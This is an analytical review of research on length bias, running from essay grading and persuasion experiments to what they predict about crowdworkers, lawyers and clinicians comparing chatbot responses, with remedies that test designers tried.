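Length did affect what students thought of the speaker. On average, they rated his expertise at 10.0 when his interview was long and 9.1 when it was short. The most informed students gave him 10.4 for a long interview and 8.2 for a short one, while the least informed gave him about 9.5 either way. Each of these group averages comes from about 20 students, and the groups didn't differ significantly, so the pattern may be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that knowledge protects people from being impressed by length. Wood and colleagues thought that informed readers noticed length too, but relied more on their view of the arguments when deciding what to believe. Someone rating how knowledgeable an answer sounds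 might reward length even if the answer doesn't change their mind.

### More arguments instead of more words

The best-known experiment on quantity and persuasion, by Petty and Cacioppo (1984), varied readers' motivation instead of their knowledge. As *“Top 10” reasons* (Weaver, Hock and Garcia, 2014) describes it, students read a case for introducing comprehensive exams at their university. Some learned that the exams would start the next year, so they might have to take them, and others that the exams would start in ten years, when the students would presumably have left.

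Each student read either three or nine arguments, which were either strong or weak. One strong argument was that a national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating if it adopted the exams. One weak argument was that testing graduate students but not undergraduates was like racial discrimination. According to a Japanese summary of the experiment, *論拠の質と数は区別しよう* ("Let's distinguish the quality of arguments from their number"), students then rated the proposal on four nine-point scales, such as good to bad and wise to foolish.

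Students with nothing at stake responded to the number of arguments, not their quality, and found nine weak arguments more persuasive than three strong ones. Students who might have to take the exams responded mainly to quality. Adding strong arguments made the case more persuasive to them, and adding weak ones made it less persuasive.

This is weaker evidence that inattentive readers are biased toward quantity than is often assumed, because nine arguments differ from three in more than length. A proposal with nine arguments for it usually is better supported than one with three, so a student who doesn't want to examine them could reasonably guess that it is better. The guess was wrong here because the experimenters had deliberately written bad arguments. Wood and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about length itself, because every version made three arguments.

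Chaiken (1980) found nearly the reverse pattern when she compared six arguments with two. Six arguments persuaded involved readers more than two did, but the number made no difference to uninvolved readers. Involved readers may have found more good reasons among the six. Chaiken thought that people who make little effort rely on easily available cues such as who the source is, and her uninvolved readers may have paid more attention to the source than to the number of arguments.

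A 1987 experiment, *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, compared nine arguments of moderate quality with three. To make some students care about the issue, the researcher let them vote on the questions for their own final exam. The number of arguments had no significant effect overall. But an effect limited to the uninvolved students would be only half as large when averaged across all students, so the experiment could easily have missed it.

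Together, these results suggest that inattentive readers use shortcuts, but length is only one of several they might use. The choice probably depends on what stands out. If two texts come from the same source and otherwise look similar, readers are more likely to notice a large difference in length.

It is also unclear what the attentive readers were responding to. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* criticizes Petty and Cacioppo's experiments, which tested their theory that people think hard about a message only when they are able and motivated to. It argues that what these experiments call argument quality mixes the strength of an argument with how desirable its claimed outcome is. The experiment by Wood and colleagues seems to have the same problem. One of its strong arguments was that environmental rules cause unemployment, while one of the weak ones was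 that they cost industrialists money. A student could reject the second because they didn't care about industrialists' profits. This makes it harder to say that informed readers were judging the reasoning, but it doesn't affect the comparison of lengths, because the long and short versions made the same claims.

### A taller pile of paper

People may respond to quantity even when they know it contains no information. Bell's *Can Irrelevant Quantity Information Influence Judgments of Productivity?* summarizes an experiment by Josephs, Giesler and Silvera (1994) in which participants put a slash through every letter c in a series of paragraphs. The researchers stopped everyone after five paragraphs, and participants put their finished pages in an outbox. Participants whose pages were attached to journals, which made a bigger pile, rated their own productivity higher on average.

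Unlike a longer essay, a bigger pile couldn't be a sign of more or better work, because everyone had done the same amount. The participants had also done the work themselves, so they knew directly what they were judging. In a later experiment, the pile's size influenced participants only if they could see it while judging.

Nobody in these experiments judged a text, and it is hard to know how well you have done at crossing out letters. The closest parallel in essay grading is the apparent advantage of reaching the second page on the SAT essay. If the pile and the second page work the same way, how long a text looks when it is judged may matter as well as how long it took to read. Bell suspects that writers pad books and publishers reject short ones for similar reasons, but the experiments didn't test that.

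### When extra material makes a text weaker

In the studies so far, extra material lowered judgments only when it was bad and readers were paying attention, but Weaver and colleagues found that even fairly good material can lower them. They took real public campaigns that listed ten reasons to do something and compared each with a shorter list of its strongest reasons. Each reader saw one list and answered on a scale of 1 to 7.

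| Campaign and readers | Answer about | Short list | Ten reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking: 34 smokers | Inclination to quit | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| Voting: 107 students | Likelihood of voting | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| Exercise: students who enjoy thinking hard | Likelihood of exercising | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Exercise: students who don't | Likelihood of exercising | 4.2 | 4.6 |

The short list had two reasons for the smokers and three for the others. The exercise figures are estimates from one group of 54 students who wanted to be fit. Only the students who liked effortful thinking responded better to the short list. The rest responded slightly better to the long list, as they would if they took length as a sign of strength, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

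Weaver and colleagues explain this by saying that readers average the reasons instead of adding them up. About 140 people who took the survey, not just the 34 smokers, rated the two strongest reasons for quitting 6.6 for seriousness and the other eight 5.8. The average for the full list is therefore

(2 × 6.6 + 8 × 5.8) ÷ 10 ≈ 6.0

so averaging predicts that the eight extra reasons should make smoking seem about 0.6 or 0.7 points less serious, even though every one of them is a real reason to quit. In fact, ratings of how serious and risky smoking is were 1.6 points lower after the long list. With so few smokers, the true drop could be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.9 points, which includes the prediction. But readers may also have skimmed the long list and missed its best points, or felt that they were getting a lecture. The experiments can't separate these explanations.

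*Argument Integration and Attitude-Change* (Friedrich, 1996) tested the same idea with another message in favor of exams for university seniors, varying the numbers of strong and weak arguments separately. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether weak arguments reduce the effect of strong ones, and this one found that they did.

These experiments are consistent with Wood and colleagues' findings because they lengthened the text in a different way. Wood and colleagues expanded the same three arguments with extra words and detail, and informed readers' opinions barely changed. Weaver and colleagues added new, weaker points, which lowered the average quality of what people read. A writer who adds a weak fourth example to an essay is doing what Weaver and colleagues did, and a careful grader might reasonably take points off for it.

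Weaver and colleagues also showed both lists to 34 other people and asked them to imagine that their job was to persuade as many smokers as possible to quit. Of these people, 88 percent recommended the list with ten reasons. The researchers' explanation is that people add when they present information and average when they evaluate it.

But the smokers also saw only one list each, while the people planning a campaign saw both. When the lists are side by side, readers can see that the long one has everything in the short one plus eight more reasons, which makes it look like the safer choice. To find out whether this matters more than the role people play, researchers would have to show ordinary readers both lists and ask which is more convincing. Until someone does, it is unclear whether readers would still penalize weaker extra material when they compare two texts directly, as crowdworkers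 do with chatbot responses.

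## What essay grading predicts about crowdworkers rating chatbot responses

A crowdworker comparing two chatbot responses is like an SAT reader in some ways and like a student in a persuasion experiment in others. Essay research can help predict preference labels, but only where rating responses is like grading essays.

### What the two jobs share

Essay graders and crowdworkers both read quickly. SAT readers spent two to three minutes on essays that averaged 290 words. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, paid 300 crowdworkers $3 each to complete a tutorial and choose the more helpful response in ten pairs. The screen blurred the text until a worker moved the mouse over it, which let the researchers record what each person read. Workers spent about a third of a second per word, or roughly a minute and a half on two responses of average length totaling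 272 words. Some people in a pilot study complained that this method slowed them down, so ordinary labeling may be faster.

Workers often decided before they had finished reading. They skipped few words at the start of a response and more toward the end, especially in the response they rejected. Someone who stops halfway through a long response can't tell whether the rest is useful or repetitive, but can still see that the response is long.

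Crowdworkers also have looser criteria than SAT readers, who had a scoring guide and anchor essays for every level. The workers in this study got detailed instructions with good and bad examples, but each still had to decide what made a response more helpful. Agreement among the three people who judged each pair was only 0.25, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The expert raters of the German and Swiss students' essays reached 0.67, but on a different measure, so the comparison is rough. With this much disagreement among crowdworkers, the longer response will lose many comparisons even if every worker slightly prefers longer responses.

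Finally, both essays and chatbot responses vary a lot in length. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected 2,205 comparisons of chatbot responses in seven languages. The two responses in a pair differed by 91 words on average. If SAT essay lengths followed a bell curve, two randomly chosen essays would differ by about 92 words on average (2 × 81.5 ÷ √π). Length therefore has about as much room to affect these choices as it had to affect SAT scores.

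### What is different

A long essay may show fluency, because a student has to work for every extra sentence. This reason for rewarding length mostly fails for chatbots, which can produce 400 words in seconds, whether or not they are useful. A chatbot's typical response length depends largely on how its developers trained it. On the Norwegian instructions in PRIMEAPE, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini averaged 395 words and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 137.

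The argument about development is stronger for chatbot responses than for essays. An SAT scorer doesn't need the essay for anything, but someone who asks a chatbot for dinner ideas may be better off with eight than with three. But accuracy also matters more for chatbots, and longer responses have more room for errors. The College Board told scorers to overlook factual errors that didn't affect the quality of an essay, whereas a wrong answer from a chatbot can mislead the person who asked.

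Essay graders also usually score one essay at a time, while labelers see two responses together, which makes a difference in length easy to notice. A study of lawyers suggests this might matter. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 write documents for 30 realistic legal tasks at three levels of quality, labeled excellent, good and intermediate, and 51 lawyers judged the results. The instructions for each level concerned qualities such as precision and depth of analysis, not length, but the better document was longer in 99.3 percent of the pairs lawyers compared.

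Lawyers choosing between two documents picked the better one 66.9 percent of the time. When they scored each document separately against a detailed list of criteria, the better one got the higher score only 54.2 percent of the time, counting ties as half. The longer documents had a clear advantage only in direct comparisons.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that direct comparison may encourage shortcuts, such as favoring the longer document, since comparing took a median of 1.9 minutes and scoring took 4.7. But direct comparison may also capture real strengths that a list of criteria misses. Because the lists worked like analytic scoring, the study doesn't show how direct comparison differs from giving each document one overall score.

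### Longer responses should win more often: supported

The essay correlations can be turned into a prediction about pairs. If length and score both follow bell curves and have a correlation of r, the longer of two randomly chosen essays scores higher with probability

½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

The SAT correlation of .62 implies that the longer of two essays gets the higher grade 71 percent of the time. The GCSE literature correlation of .46, from an exam where students knew the subject, implies 65 percent. If labelers respond to length as essay graders do, they should prefer the longer response about two thirds of the time.

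The lawyers' choices fit this well. The better document was nearly always the longer one, so they must have chosen the longer one about 67 percent of the time.

The annotators in PRIMEAPE chose the longer response about as often on average, but the rate varied widely between languages. They judged each pair on several criteria, including relevance (which response completed the user's request). The table shows how often they preferred the longer response.

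| Language | Comparisons | Relevance | Truthfulness | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,242 | 58.6% | 50.1% | 60.9% |
| French | 103 | 78.8% | 47.7% | 78.0% |
| Hindi | 200 | 85.6% | 72.3% | 86.7% |
| Norwegian | 174 | 55.9% | 49.7% | 58.3% |
| Spanish | 86 | 52.9% | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Urdu | 200 | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Yoruba | 200 | 57.6% | 61.6% | 63.9% |
| Average of languages | | 65.4% | 57.2% | 67.8% |

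These percentages appear to count a tie as half a win, which pulls them toward 50. Annotators called 72 percent of all pairs a tie on truthfulness, so ties partly explain the low figures in that column. Ties also exaggerate the gap between Hindi and Urdu, because annotators called 2 percent of Hindi pairs and 33.5 percent of Urdu pairs a tie on overall quality. Among the pairs that weren't tied, the longer response won about 87 percent of the time in Hindi and 78 percent in Urdu.

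The differences between languages may have little to do with the languages themselves. Only 15 annotators covered all seven languages, and a single annotator labeled each pair, so the taste of two or three people could determine a language's figure. The Spanish result comes from so few pairs that it could easily be chance. Length also varied by model. In Hindi, GPT-4o-mini wrote more than twice as much as two of the other models, and annotators may simply have thought its Hindi was better.

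In most languages, the longer response did about as well on overall quality as on relevance. In French, it won 79 percent of the time on relevance and 78 percent on overall quality, but had no advantage on truthfulness. This fits the idea that annotators liked longer responses because those responses did more of what the user had asked. Or the longer responses may only have looked more complete.

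Unlike typical crowdworkers, these annotators worked in-house for the data-labeling company Toloka, wrote a reason for every judgment and spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair. The best evidence about crowdworkers comes from Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026). *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* analyzes ratings that 1,396 crowdworkers gave in late 2023. Each worker held several conversations. In each one, up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the worker rated every answer from 1 to 100.

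Chen and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt, adjusting for the model that wrote them, their position on the screen and 11 other features of the text. Length had the strongest association with ratings. A response one standard deviation longer than another got 5.6 more points on average. The corresponding differences were 3.7 points for relevance to the prompt and 1.9 points for lists and headings.

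Still, length explained much less of the ratings than it did on the SAT, where it accounted for 39 percent of the variance in scores. Which model wrote a response and where it appeared on the screen explained 19.5 percent of the variation in ratings of responses to the same prompt. Adding all 12 text features, only one of which was length, raised that to 25.6 percent. The 19.5 percent probably includes some of length's influence, because certain models consistently write more than others.

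Other crowdworker data also suggest that length has a small effect. De Langis and colleagues used pairs from a collection of preference labels that Anthropic described in 2022. In those pairs, chosen responses averaged 142 words and rejected ones 130, a difference of 9 percent. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained reward models on labels from the same collection and found that features such as length had weak effects on their own.

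Studies of other kinds of judgment give mixed results. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found no link between the average length of a chatbot's answers and how much it persuaded people. The study had only about 100 people in each of four conditions, so it could have missed a modest link. Persuading someone is also different from winning a comparison.

*When AI Gives Advice* (2025) compared AI rewrites of Reddit comments that offered advice on well-being. Rewrites by the AI alone averaged 317 words, while those with expert guidance averaged 120, and readers thought the expert-guided ones were the worst. This fits a preference for longer responses, but the expert guidance changed more than their length.

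Overall, the evidence supports the prediction that crowdworkers tend to prefer longer chatbot responses. How often they do depends a great deal on the task and the raters, and the preference doesn't by itself prove bias.

### What crowdworkers say about length

In the data that Chen and colleagues analyzed, workers could comment on each conversation, and their comments suggest that many wanted longer answers. At least 24 percent of workers asked for more length or detail at some point, while at least 7 percent asked for something shorter. These figures come from a program that searched the comments for such requests. It missed most of them and flagged some comments that made no such request, so the true percentages are probably higher, but it missed both kinds of request at similar rates.

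The workers' ratings matched these comments. Workers who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. The pattern held when the researchers predicted later ratings using only requests from earlier conversations. For these workers, the preference for length seems to have been partly a matter of taste. It would be odd to call it a bias when someone asks for more detail and then rates detailed answers higher.

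Length may also have affected how people judged other qualities. Workers rated their favorite response to each opening prompt on seven traits, and they tended to see longer responses as more factual and covering more viewpoints. A longer response has room for more viewpoints, but it is less clear why it would be more factual, unless people took "factual" to mean containing more facts. Similarly, a longer interview made the speaker seem more expert to Wood and colleagues' readers. Both effects were small.

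### JudgmentBench's length reversal

Ratings of ordinary responses can't show the effect of changing only length. Yang and colleagues came closer to measuring that effect with a follow-up study in which the weaker document was longer.

They kept the excellent document from each pair and had the same model write the weaker one again, with the same instructions about quality plus a target length. The target kept the difference in length the same but reversed its direction:

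target = 2 × words in excellent document − words in weaker document

If the excellent document had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new weaker document would have about 3,000. The researchers accepted the first complete version that was within 5 percent of the target length and longer than the excellent document. Lawyers who had judged the original pair then judged the new pair, with the two documents in random order. The researchers stopped after 300 judgments from 12 lawyers.

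| Excellent document compared with | Judgments | Win rate when longer | Win rate when shorter | Fall in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 31.7 (14.6 to 46.9) |
| Good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 19.2 (4.3 to 33.8) |
| Both | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 26.7 (11.3 to 41.1) |

The excellent documents had won 70.3 percent of comparisons when they were longer, but won only 43.7 percent when they were shorter.

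To estimate how much of their original advantage was due to length, Yang and colleagues used a simple model. It assumes that an excellent document gets L percentage points from being longer and Q points from everything else. When it becomes the shorter document, it loses L points instead of gaining them:

70.3 = 50 + Q + L

43.7 = 50 + Q − L

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2L = 26.6, so L is 13.3. Adding them gives 114 = 100 + 2Q, so Q is 7.0. The excellent documents originally won 20.3 percentage points above an even split. In this model, 13.3 of those points, or 66 percent, are associated with length and the other 7.0 with other differences. If the documents had been equally long, the excellent ones would have won 57 percent of the time.

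These estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent intervals are 5.7 to 20.5 points for length and 0.7 to 13.2 points for the rest, so length's share could plausibly be from 44 to 94 percent. The intervals account for how other lawyers might have judged, but only partly for how results might have differed with other legal tasks.

The model also assumes that being longer helps as much as being shorter hurts, and that rewriting the weaker document changed nothing that mattered except its length. The second assumption is doubtful because a 3,000-word legal document may cover issues that the 1,000-word version left out, even if the model writing it was told to be less thorough.

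Suppose the excellent document lost 10 points in the second round because of this extra substance. Length would then explain only 16.6 of the 26.6 points it lost, so L would be 8.3, and Q would be 20.3 − 8.3 = 12.0. Length's share of the original advantage would fall from 66 percent to 41 percent. But asking for more words could also have made the weaker document repetitive. If that had helped the excellent document by 10 points, L would be 18.3 and Q only 2.0.

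Carelessness is another possible explanation. If the returning lawyers had guessed, the excellent documents would have won about 50 percent of the time, and with only 12 lawyers, 43.7 percent may not be reliably different from that. Having some lawyers judge unchanged pairs again would have helped to rule this out.

Even so, this is the strongest evidence here that length can affect a choice between two AI responses. It also bears on whether people penalize weaker extra material when they can compare two texts. Smokers who saw only one list of reasons to quit responded worse to the long list, but these lawyers saw both documents, and the weaker one did better when it was longer. The two studies differ too much to show that seeing both texts caused the different results, though the results are consistent with that.

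The lawyers were not crowdworkers, and typical chatbot responses are much shorter than these legal documents. The same experiment with crowdworkers and everyday questions could give a larger or smaller effect.

### Expertise should not remove the effect: supported

Length influences even expert readers of essays. The trained TOEFL raters gave it more weight than the trainee teachers did, and even Wood and colleagues' best-informed students gave the speaker more credit for a long interview. So experts judging chatbots might also favor longer responses.

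The reversal supports this, since the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study had a median of ten years of experience. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) report something similar for medicine. They analyzed 26,804 comparisons by more than 736 clinicians, who didn't know which models had written the answers. The preferred answers were systematically longer than the rejected ones.

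Elhassan and colleagues call this a verbosity bias, but their data don't establish that. They predicted the clinicians' choices from the clinicians' own ratings of the answers. On a measure of fit where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, accuracy and harmlessness together scored .55. Length, clarity and completeness, which they called surface features, scored .59. But clarity and completeness are hardly superficial in a medical answer, since an incomplete one can leave out a warning. All the features together scored .73, so the two groups of features mostly explained the same choices.

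Experts can also apply their knowledge only to what they read. Based on the published length figures, three documents for a typical legal task totaled roughly 4,500 words. Lawyers made three comparisons among them, at a median of 1.9 minutes each. Even if the first comparison usually took much longer than the others, the lawyers can hardly have read every word. A lawyer who skims may rely on length for much the same reason as a crowdworker does.

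These studies show that expertise doesn't remove the preference for length. Expertise might still reduce it, but none of the studies gave the same pairs to experts and crowdworkers.

### Readers who know or care less should favor length more: untested

In the persuasion experiments, length most clearly affected the opinions of the least informed readers. Crowdworkers may know just as little when they compare two answers about tax law or an unfamiliar programming language, so length may sway their ratings too.

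The existing data contain only hints about this prediction, and some of them point against it. Chen and colleagues found that length mattered more in conversations about controversial topics, by 1.7 rating points per standard deviation of length. People presumably care more about those topics than about most others, so the prediction implies a smaller effect. Length also mattered more when the worker had written a longer prompt, which might be a sign of interest. But a controversial question may need a longer answer because there are more viewpoints to explain, and a long, detailed request may need one too. Neither result compares attentive and inattentive readers of the same responses.

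The mouse-tracking study did measure attention. Workers who agreed with each other had uncovered 58 percent of the words, compared with 57 percent for workers who disagreed. De Langis and colleagues took this as a sign that skimming doesn't necessarily make labels worse. But two people who skim and both choose the longer response will also agree, just as two graders would if they both counted words. Researchers could test for this by checking whether workers who skipped more text chose the longer response more often.

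A better experiment would vary attention directly. Researchers could show all workers the same pairs of responses but tell only half that they will have to answer questions about both. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking such questions, especially about the last parts of responses, to get people to read to the end. If the workers who expected questions chose the longer response less often, that would support the prediction. Comparing workers who know a subject well with workers who don't would test the effect of knowledge, although people who know a subject usually care more about it.

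### The effect should shrink when lengths are similar: untested for small differences

If readers respond to length, they should respond less to a difference of 20 words than to one of 200. SAT essay scores rose by an average of 1.3 points per 100 words. If that held for every pair of essays, then excluding ties, the longer one would score higher 57 percent of the time when it was 25 words longer, 63 percent at 50 words, 75 percent at 100 and 91 percent at 200.

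The lawyers' choices didn't follow this pattern. Yang and colleagues divided the original comparisons into four groups by the difference in word count:

| Difference in words | Better document won |
|---|---|
| 3 to 337 | 64.0% |
| 337 to 595 | 67.1% |
| 596 to 961 | 70.7% |
| 962 to 3,171 | 65.7% |

The better document was nearly always the longer one, so this is also roughly how often the longer document won. Its win rate didn't clearly rise with the difference in length. This is surprising because the pairs with the largest differences probably mostly matched an excellent document with an intermediate one, so both quality and length should have raised the win rate in the last row. Yang and colleagues suggest that readers may notice which document is longer without paying much attention to how much longer it is.

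In the reversal, by contrast, the size of the length difference may have mattered. Excellent documents were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones, and reversing that difference lowered their win rate by 31.7 points. They were typically 1.4 times as long as good ones, and reversing that difference lowered their win rate by 19.2 points. The intervals overlap so much, however, that the gap between the two drops could be chance.

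Neither result shows much about small differences in length. Even the first row includes differences of up to 337 words, more than the length of an average SAT essay. Readers may see any document several hundred words longer as the long one. A difference of 20 or 30 words between everyday chatbot responses may be too small to notice.

Chen and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Later in each conversation, workers rated two responses from the same model, which probably differed less in length than responses from different models. For these later responses, the association between length and ratings was 1.8 points per standard deviation, about a third as strong as for the opening prompts. This fits the prediction, but the two responses probably also differed less in quality, and conversations may change in other ways after the first prompt. The simplest test would be to sort crowdworkers'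 choices by the difference in length, including pairs that differ by only a few words.

### Long responses with visible errors may lose: supported for clinicians only

Length can also lower a text's rating, as it did when the trainee teachers rated weak essays, possibly because the long ones contained more mistakes. The same could happen to chatbot responses if raters notice the errors. If a model makes one factual error every 500 words on average, scattered at random, a 100-word response has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one error, and a 400-word response has a 55 percent chance.

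The medical data suggest that readers penalize errors they notice. For about 5,200 comparisons, Elhassan and colleagues could check each clinician's choice against that clinician's own accuracy ratings. Clinicians chose the answer they considered more accurate in 61 percent of comparisons and the less accurate one in only 2.1 percent. They rated both answers equally accurate in the remaining 37 percent, which left more room for length and other features to affect the choice. However, clinicians who liked an answer overall may have rated it as more accurate for that reason.

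Another result seems to conflict with this. Fifty percent of long answers and 24 percent of short ones had accuracy ratings at or below the rubric's threshold for a clinically meaningful failure. If preferred answers were longer, and longer answers were wrong more often, one might expect that clinicians often chose the less accurate answer.

Differences between questions can explain this. Suppose an easy question gets correct answers of 100 and 150 words, and a hard one gets wrong answers of 400 and 500 words. If raters prefer the longer answer each time, longer answers will be more popular and more often wrong, even though nobody chose a less accurate answer over a more accurate one. Answers to longer case descriptions were inaccurate more often, 39 percent of the time compared with 24 percent for shorter ones, and hard cases may well need longer answers.

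Crowdworkers usually know less about the subject than these clinicians, and they can only mark a response down for errors they notice. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that people judge assertive responses to be more factual than they are. Raters who skip the end of a response are also more likely to miss errors there.

A worker may choose a longer response despite an obvious flaw. One prompt in the mouse-tracking study asked for interesting flavorings to mix into beef patties. A 16-word response suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other response, at about 60 words, mentioned mayonnaise and mustard, claimed that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon," and promised more interesting uses for it without giving any. De Langis and colleagues show how one worker read the responses. The worker lingered on the claim about a weapon, then chose the longer response. This is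 only one choice, and the worker may have found the response funny or preferred its condiments.

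## Remedies that test designers tried

Test designers have tried to weaken the link between length and scores by changing how they train graders, what they ask graders to judge and what they ask students to write. Developers of scoring programs have tried to correct for length afterwards. Most of these remedies have a counterpart in preference labeling, but researchers have tested only some of the counterparts.

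### Training and anchor essays of varied length

Fleckenstein and colleagues cite a 2011 proposal by Bejar to train graders on essays that vary in length at every score level, so that graders see that short essays can be good. If all the sample essays that scored 5 are long, a trainee can learn to recognize a 5 by its length. Including one with 200 words and another with 450 makes the trainee look for something else that they share.

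The College Board reportedly promised to release shorter sample essays that had earned high scores. That might have changed what students believed about length, but it would have affected grading only if graders had trained on those essays.

Suitable essays are hard to find. In the collection Fleckenstein and colleagues used for their experiment, only 22 of the 350 essays with a score of 4 were in the shortest third. An unusual essay is also more likely to have the wrong score, so a test maker would want extra experts to check each one.

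The studies of training have conflicting results and don't test Bejar's proposal directly. In the Ohio study presented in *WAC in High School Settings*, six teams of teachers learned to use the scoring rubric (the written guide to what each score means) and four did not. The table shows how closely the teams' scores followed word count.

| Teachers | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| High school | .60 | .71 |
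| College | .62 | .64 |

The presenters concluded that schools should train teachers to use a rubric instead of just giving it to them. But training made almost no difference among the college teachers, and with only 42 essays, even the larger gap among the high school teachers could be due to chance. Training more clearly made teachers stricter. Trained teams gave an average of 16 points out of 40, and untrained teams gave 22.

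But Fleckenstein and colleagues cite two studies in which experienced graders' scores followed length slightly more closely than novices' did. One is by Barkaoui (2010). In the other, *A Comparison of Newly-Trained and Experienced Raters on a Standardized Writing Assessment*, Attali (2016) recruited 48 crowdworkers, who scored 20 practice essays in about half an hour and saw the correct score after each one. Eighteen passed, and 14 of those then scored 100 more essays. Attali compared them with 16 graders who had at least nine months' experience.

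These results don't necessarily contradict the Ohio study, because Attali's novices had received training too. Learning a rubric could make graders rely less on length, while months of scoring could make them rely on it more.

The difference that Attali found may also be partly due to inconsistency. The new graders' scores had a median correlation of .77 with the experienced group's average, compared with .88 for the experienced graders. Inconsistent scoring weakens every correlation. If the experienced graders' scores correlated with length at .60, one would expect the new graders' scores to correlate at about

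.60 × .77 ÷ .88 ≈ .53

even if both groups cared equally about length.

The training test shows why varied essays could be useful. Trainees earned three points for an exact score and one point for a score that was off by one, and they needed 38 points to pass. Suppose the practice essays had the same mix of scores as the essays that the experienced graders scored later. Giving every essay a 4 would have earned about 34 points, close to the trainees' median of 35. Scoring by word count alone would have earned about 39, enough to pass, if length correlated with the correct scores at .6. Counting words would have helped much less if the practice essays had varied in length at every score level.

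Labelers could take a similar test before they start work. *Systems and methods for computer-based training of crowd-sourced raters*, a patent on Attali's method, describes sessions of about 30 minutes that replace conventional training, which can take hours or days. A session for preference labelers could use 20 pairs of responses, with the shorter response better in half of them. A labeler who always chose the longer response would get 10 right, compared with about 13 if the longer response were better in two thirds of the pairs. However, labelers might learn to distrust long responses even when they are better. No one has tested whether such training would improve preference labels.

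### Analytic rubrics

In the TOEFL study of six traits, analytic scoring did not limit the effect of length to the traits that need space. A long essay might be expected to earn extra credit for development but not for punctuation, yet scores on all six traits correlated with word count, at .60 to .88.

Fluency may explain part of this, but graders also have trouble judging traits separately. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite a 1966 study in which trainee teachers were told to grade only content, but errors in punctuation, grammar and spelling still affected the grades they gave. In a 2010 study they also cite, good essays with errors got lower scores even on criteria for content alone. In another 2010 study, organization was the best predictor of content scores on foreign-language essays, followed by length.

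Asking for separate scores may not change much about how graders read. Barkaoui (2007), in *Rating scale impact on EFL essay marking*, had four teachers score 24 essays with both a holistic scale and a scale for separate traits, and asked them to think aloud. The teachers went through similar steps with both scales but agreed with each other more when they used the holistic one, so separate scores may be somewhat less reliable as well as slower to produce.

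Adding up the trait scores can make the problem worse. If each of k traits correlates with length at r, and the traits correlate with each other at ρ, the correlation between their total and length is

k × r ÷ √(k + k(k − 1)ρ)

With three traits, r = .5 and ρ = .6, the total score correlates .58 with length. Length therefore accounts for 34 percent of the variance in the total, compared with 25 percent in each trait score. Adding the scores averages out what is particular to each trait and keeps what they share, including any common response to length. The College Board reported three separate scores after 2016, but a university that added them would have lost some of the benefit of separate scoring.

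The counterpart for chatbots is to ask labelers about accuracy, relevance and other qualities separately. The 2026 PRIMEAPE comparisons did this, and longer responses had a smaller advantage on truthfulness than on overall quality, partly because of ties. In JudgmentBench, also from 2026, scoring documents against a detailed list reduced the advantage of longer ones, but it also made lawyers worse at identifying the better document.

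### Word limits

A word limit reduces the differences in length that graders can reward. O'Brien (2018), in *Applying the ‘Write Short’ Concept in a University Degree Assessment Strategy*, also argues that short limits improve assignments, because writing concisely takes time and skill. If so, a limit tests whether a student can decide what to leave out, which an open-ended essay doesn't.

A length limit can weaken the correlation between length and scores without changing how much graders value length. The distinction hardly matters to students, because the limit keeps any of them from gaining much by writing a longer essay.

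However, a maximum affects only the students who would have exceeded it. If lengths on the 2005 SAT essay followed a bell curve, a 300-word maximum would have shortened about 45 percent of the essays and reduced the spread of lengths from about 82 words to 51. Length would still have accounted for about 20 percent of the variance in scores, by the usual formula for a narrower range. A tight maximum also hides the difference between a student who can write 300 good words in 25 minutes and one who can write 450.

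Some tests set a minimum length. The essay task in IELTS, an English test used for university admission and immigration, has long asked for at least 250 words. A minimum gives students a rough idea of how much graders expect, but a fast writer can still write 400 words and benefit from the extra length.

Fleckenstein and colleagues recommend that teachers say what length they expect, and note that the right length depends on the kind of text. An argumentative essay must be long enough to give reasons and examples, while readers usually want an email to be brief. A grader who learned to reward length in essays could therefore misjudge emails, and the same may be true of a labeler who compares legal explanations in one task and short factual answers in the next.

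A word limit is easier to apply to chatbots than to students. The method behind JudgmentBench's length reversal could also produce pairs of equal length, so labelers would have to choose on some basis other than length. But the labels would then contain no information about how long a response should be, and a chatbot trained only on such pairs would not learn that some users want a sentence and others want a page.

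### More time and a source text

The College Board changed several things at once when it redesigned the SAT essay in March 2016. Marini, Westrick and colleagues (2019) describe the new task in *Validity of SAT® Essay Scores for Predicting First-Year Grades*. Students had 50 minutes instead of 25. They read a published argument of 650 to 750 words and explained how its author tried to persuade readers, without saying whether they agreed. Only the text changed from test to test, so students knew the instructions in advance.

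Giving students a source text should weaken the link between length and scores. On the 2005 test, a student might write a short essay only because they couldn't think of an example, while the redesigned test supplied the material. Graders could also check an essay against the source, which gave them more to reward than they had with an essay about competition or failure. But a source also makes it easier to fill a page with quotation and summary.

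Marini and colleagues studied 183,460 students at 171 four-year colleges. Students with higher essay scores tended to get better grades in their first-semester English and writing courses, and the scores improved predictions based on the SAT's reading and writing section. None of the published tables relates essay scores to length, so they can't show whether the correlation between the two fell below the .62 that the College Board had found in 2007.

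Essay scores can predict college grades to some extent even if they overvalue length, because abler students may write longer essays and college instructors may overvalue length too. The redesign changed the time limit, the task and the scoring method at once, so a lower correlation wouldn't have shown which change was responsible. The College Board dropped the essay from its national test in 2021.

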